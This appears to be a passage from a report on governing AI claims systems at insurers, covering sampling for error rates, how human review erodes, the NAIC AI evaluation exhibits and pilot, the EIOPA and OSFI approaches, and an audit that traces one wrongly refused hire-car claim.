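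If an insurer finds 13 errors in a sample of 1,000 claims, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2.1%. Two errors in 300 would give the same assurance with fewer claims to check, but a good system would often fail that test. A system with a true error rate of 1% has an 86% chance of making at most 13 errors in 1,000 claims, but only a 42% chance of making at most two in 300. The insurer should also limit repeat attempts, because a system with an error rate of 2.1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

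Withdrawing automation should be easier than expanding it. Only the risk committee can move the system up a stage, but either the head of claims or the chief risk officer, acting alone, can move it down on the same day. They must do so if an indicator reaches its limit, if the vendor changes the model without notice, or if too few trained staff remain for the fallback. The committee then needs new evidence before it can move the system up again. Because frequent moves would disrupt the claims department, a warning leads only to an investigation.

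### How cost pressure erodes review

An insurer's human review can gradually stop being effective without anyone deciding to end it. If referrals grow by 15% a year and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available for each case falls by about half in five years, for example from eight minutes to four. The written procedure stays the same, and each year's budget looks reasonable compared with the previous year's.

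Samples can shrink in the same way. Suppose a manager cuts the monthly sample from 500 claims to 200 to save money, and nobody changes the warning threshold of ten errors. The hire-car fault would then produce about ten errors in each sample instead of 25, so it would trigger the warning in only about half of months. The reported number of errors would also fall, which can look like an improvement.

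Other small changes have the same effect. A department may leave a reviewer's post vacant, keep a shortcut introduced after a storm, or refer fewer claims because the team is behind. Pressure is strongest when the budget already includes savings from a level of automation that the system has not yet reached, because the head of claims must then approve the next stage or explain a shortfall.

The insurer can also monitor the amount of human review. The risk department would report the typical time per case, the share of planned checks that staff completed, and the number of trained people available for the fallback. Any reduction below the approved level would require the risk committee's consent and an estimate of how many more errors would get through. The committee may still agree, since a system that has made very few errors for two years may need fewer checks, and the money could do more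 good elsewhere.

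## Evidence that supervisors ask insurers to produce

After the hire-car fault, the motor insurer has records of what went wrong, when staff stopped the payments and which customers it repaid. A supervisor who arrives a year later can judge the insurer only by such records. In 2026 US state regulators tested a standard set of questions to obtain them. European and Canadian supervisors expect similar evidence but give insurers more choice over its form.

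### The NAIC's model bulletin

The NAIC issued its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI on 4 December 2023. It takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance regulator issues its own version, which creates no new law but explains how existing statutes, such as those on unfair trade practices and claims settlement, apply to AI. Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera (2024) make this point about Connecticut's version in *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*. An insurer may show that it complies with those statutes in ways the bulletin does not describe. However, having a well-written programme for managing AI does not excuse an insurer whose AI system wrongly denies claims.

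The bulletin calls for a written programme with four parts. The general guidelines make senior management responsible for AI and answerable to the board, and they cover each system from design to retirement. The governance part sets out who decides what. The part on risk management and internal controls covers the inventory, data quality, testing and record-keeping. The last part covers vendors, including checks before purchase and contract terms such as audit rights.

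About half of US states had adopted the NAIC's model AI bulletin in full or in part by April 2026, according to Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026). Some states added duties, such as the yearly certification that Connecticut requires, as Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) explains. The bulletin lists the kinds of documents an examiner may request but doesn't include specific questions, so each state had to write its own.

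### What regulators ask for in Exhibits A to D

The NAIC drafted the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, now called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, to give states a common set of questions. It has four questionnaires, called exhibits. The table describes version 5.0.

| Exhibit | What regulators ask for |
|---|---|
| A: Extent of use | Number of AI systems in each area of work; number of models that directly affect customers or materially affect finances, split into GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and other models; the insurer's method of rating risk; a model inventory |
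| B: Written programme | Either a narrative answer or a checklist, in which the insurer gives the document and page that cover each of 16 points, such as complaints, vendors and the ORSA |
| C: High-risk models | 15 details of each model, including its version, limitations, tests, date of last test and any action by a regulator over its use |
| D: Data | Use and source of 24 named types of data, such as age, driving behaviour, voice analysis and social media |

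Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. An insurer with a good inventory can offer that instead of Exhibit A.

The hardest question for the motor insurer is in the narrative version of Exhibit B. For systems that directly affect customers, regulators ask whether a person is involved, whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The motor insurer would have to answer that it makes 60,000 payments a year that nobody reviews first, and then use its monthly samples to show that this is safe.

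Exhibit C has a weakness because each insurer sets its own criteria for "high-risk". The averaging method rated the motor insurer's fraud model as medium, so the model might have been left out of Exhibit C. Regulators can catch this only if they read the rating method and the inventory they request in Exhibit A, and question ratings that look too low.

### What changed during the pilot

Ten states had signed up for the pilot by February 2026, according to NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). California and Louisiana joined later, bringing the total to 12. The pilot began in March and was due to run through September. Some states used the tool's exhibits in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

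The pilot showed that insurers and regulators sometimes used the same word to mean different things. In NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes from version 4.0 to 5.0, staff explain that they distinguished AI systems from the models inside them, defined agentic AI and restored a definition of GLMs. They also added questions about explainability and the oversight of vendors' models, and explicitly requested an inventory.

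Version 5.0 also changes how insurers should rate their systems. Its checklist covers the inherent risk of unfair practices, meaning the risk before controls, whereas the February draft covered the "residual" risk left after controls.

The document was renamed to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. It supplements the handbooks that examiners already use, and those handbooks still determine which companies they examine. The document is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

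The NAIC's summary gives results about the questions, but it does not show how many insurers had weak controls or whether any answer led an examiner to a fault. The pilot is therefore better evidence that insurers can complete the exhibits than that completing them protects customers. The NAIC planned two more rounds of comment and a decision on version 7.0 at its national meeting in November 2026. Each state may alter the questions, so an insurer should work from the version its own regulator sends.

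Individual states have also acted. In November, California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reports a proposal that would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions.

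### The trade groups' objections

Trade groups heavily criticized the project before the pilot began (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, December 2025). The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked regulators to leave out systems that do not make decisions on their own. Regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to the minutes in NAIC (2025). They were right, because even though the motor insurer's fraud model only refers claims to investigators, a false referral can harm a customer more than anything else the insurer's AI systems do.

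ACLI also objected to the complexity of the questions. Regulators accepted part of this argument and limited several questions to "material" systems. In version 5.0, either the regulator sets the threshold for materiality or the insurer explains its own. Regulators may also accept answers that the insurer has already given to another state. This helps an insurer licensed in 40 states only if those states ask similar questions, and they are not required to.

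Another worry is that insurers will treat the questions as requirements. Version 5.0 states that its questions about the written programme create no new requirements for it. This is legally accurate, but an insurer that must name a document and page for each of 16 points will probably write a page for any point it has not covered. In Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises insurers to treat a pilot request as an early examination that may affect what regulators look at later. When regulators call the tool optional, they mean that states can choose whether to use it. An insurer that receives the questions under a state's examination powers has to answer them.

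On confidentiality, regulators replied that they would use those same examination powers (NAIC, 2026), and version 5.0 includes an instruction for them to cite the laws that protect the answers. Those laws protect the regulator's copy, but a court can still order the insurer to hand over its own records, as one did with UnitedHealth's records on nH Predict. Insurers' lawyers may therefore prefer that staff write down as little as possible about a system's faults. This is a real drawback of asking for evidence, but without such records an insurer can neither find the customers it harmed nor show that it repaid them.

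### How Europe and Canada differ

EIOPA's August 2025 Opinion adds no new duties. In about August 2027, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors apply the Opinion, not individual insurers. Until then, an insurer that operates in several EU countries may face quite different requests, since EIOPA has no equivalent of the NAIC's exhibits.

Canada's OSFI, which supervises insurers, sets out its own expectations for them in Guideline E-23. The guideline covers models of every kind, including GLMs, whether or not they count as AI. OSFI expects insurers to have an inventory that includes recently retired models, a risk rating for each model, and records of each model's review, approval and monitoring.

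| | NAIC supplement | EIOPA Opinion | OSFI Guideline E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Optional questions that states ask under existing powers | Guidance to national supervisors on existing law | The supervisor's own expectations |
| Coverage | AI, including GLMs | AI as the EU's AI Act defines it | All models |
| Form of evidence | Four standard exhibits | No set form | Model inventory, ratings and records |
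| Next date | Decision on version 7.0 planned for November 2026 | Review of supervisory practice, about August 2027 | Applies from 1 May 2027 |

The motor insurer could satisfy most of these requests with one file, provided that it collects the evidence as the work happens.

### Proof that a policy works

Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told state regulators in August that two companies can have the same written policy but very different governance in practice. According to the minutes in NAIC (2026), the answer insurers most consistently give Imsirovic about governance is that a human is in the loop. Insurers mostly give these answers in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation.

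Imsirovic would look for records of action, because a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence. The records could show that the insurer adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review after monitoring found a problem. They could also show a case in which a person challenged the result, or a vendor update that the insurer tested and could have reversed.

This is a better test than reading the policy, but an insurer can easily find a single example. In the earlier comparison of two insurers, the careless reviewers corrected 27 wrong refusals a year and missed 123, so their employer could show a supervisor a different correction every fortnight. The supervisor should therefore choose the cases at random and ask what share of planted errors the reviewers catch.

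A version number also does not fully prove that the live system is the one the insurer approved. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when they had ten times the computing budget, without being retrained. The insurer should therefore add an agent's access rights and computing budget to its record of settings and tools, and date each change.

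### The file for the claims system

The table lists what the motor insurer could keep for its claims settlement system. The details are invented, and some come from the hire-car fault.

| What the insurer must show | Evidence of a policy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| It rated the system | Rating method and definitions of "severe" | High rating dated before release, and a new rating before any rise in the payment limit |
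| It tested the system | Test plan with pass marks | Results dated before approval, including the tests that the system failed and what the team changed |
| It checks vendor updates | Contract clause on notice of changes | Nightly test results, and an update that IT reversed |
| People review refusals | Procedure that requires a handler's decision | 30 of 50 planted errors caught, 90 of 3,000 refusals changed, and logs of the documents that handlers opened |
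| It detects faults | List of indicators and thresholds | March sample with 25 errors, and the order of 2 April that stopped automatic hire-car payments |
| It can stop the system | Emergency plan | Timed test of the switch, with a list of any payments that still went out |
| It corrects errors | Repayment procedure | Bank records of 200 payments of €900, matched to the list of affected customers |

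The failures in the last column make the file more convincing, even if a supervisor may not like that the reviewers missed 20 of the 50 planted errors or that the hire-car fault lasted 32 days. A system that settles 60,000 claims a year will make some mistakes, and a supervisor who sees none will suspect that nobody looked for them. The insurer should add what it did next, such as doubling the monthly sample.

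The date of each document matters because staff can write a missing test report after the supervisor asks for it. The insurer can store each document in a system that records when it arrived and keeps earlier versions. The head of claims, as the owner, should make sure the file is complete, but the risk department should add its own sample results directly so that the claims department cannot edit them.

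Exhibit C makes a good cover sheet, even for an insurer outside the United States, since the inventory already holds many of the exhibit's 15 details. The insurer needs to take care with the field that states whether the model automates a decision, augments it by suggesting an answer, or only supplies information. The claims system automates payments but augments refusals, which a handler decides, so entering only "augments" would hide 60,000 payments that nobody reviews.

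### Following one denied claim

Each department can have good evidence for its own step while a customer still gets the wrong result. Internal audit can discover this by following one claim through every department. The auditor should choose the claim from the refusal letters the insurer sent, because a list from the claims department might leave out awkward cases.

Suppose the auditor picks a customer who claimed €900 for a hire car on 11 March. The system marked the claim for refusal, a handler agreed, and the insurer sent the refusal letter the next day.

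| Step | What the auditor does | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compares the claim form with what the system received | They match |
| Version | Compares the version in the log with the approval | Approved on 3 March, but with test claims that used the old policy wording |
| Output | Runs the claim through the same version ten times | Refused every time |
| Correctness | Has a senior handler decide the claim without seeing the earlier decision | The claim was valid |
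| Human review | Checks which documents the first handler opened, and for how long | 70 seconds on the system's summary; policy wording not opened |
| Letter | Compares the stated reason with the file and calls the number given | The reason matches, and a person answers |
| Correction | Looks for the claim in the April recheck | Missing, because staff rechecked only claims that the system had paid |
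| Reporting | Looks for the claim in the figures for the risk committee | Counted as a correct refusal |

The data team can show an approved version, the claims department can show a handler's decision, and the risk department can show a completed recheck, but the customer still has not received the €900. The insurer now has to recheck every hire-car refusal since 1 March, pay the customers it wrongly refused, and correct the figures it gave the committee.

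Someone should check why the decision took 70 seconds before blaming the handler. If the handler had 60 refusals to decide that day, the fault lies with the staffing. If other handlers with the same workload opened the policy, the fault may lie with the handler or the handler's training.

The third test is possible only while the old version exists. If the vendor has withdrawn it, the auditor can see from the stored input and output what the system decided, but cannot check whether it would decide the same way again. The insurer can avoid this by requiring the vendor to keep old versions available for a fixed period.

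One claim shows whether the records connect, but it gives little evidence of how often a control fails. If handlers skip the policy wording in 10% of refusals, checking one refused claim has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Checking 25 randomly chosen refused claims has a 93% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁵). If none of the 25 shows the problem, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

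The auditor should also select some claims by the date they arrived. A sample drawn only from refusal letters would miss the claim of a customer who gave up after the third request for photographs and so never received a letter.
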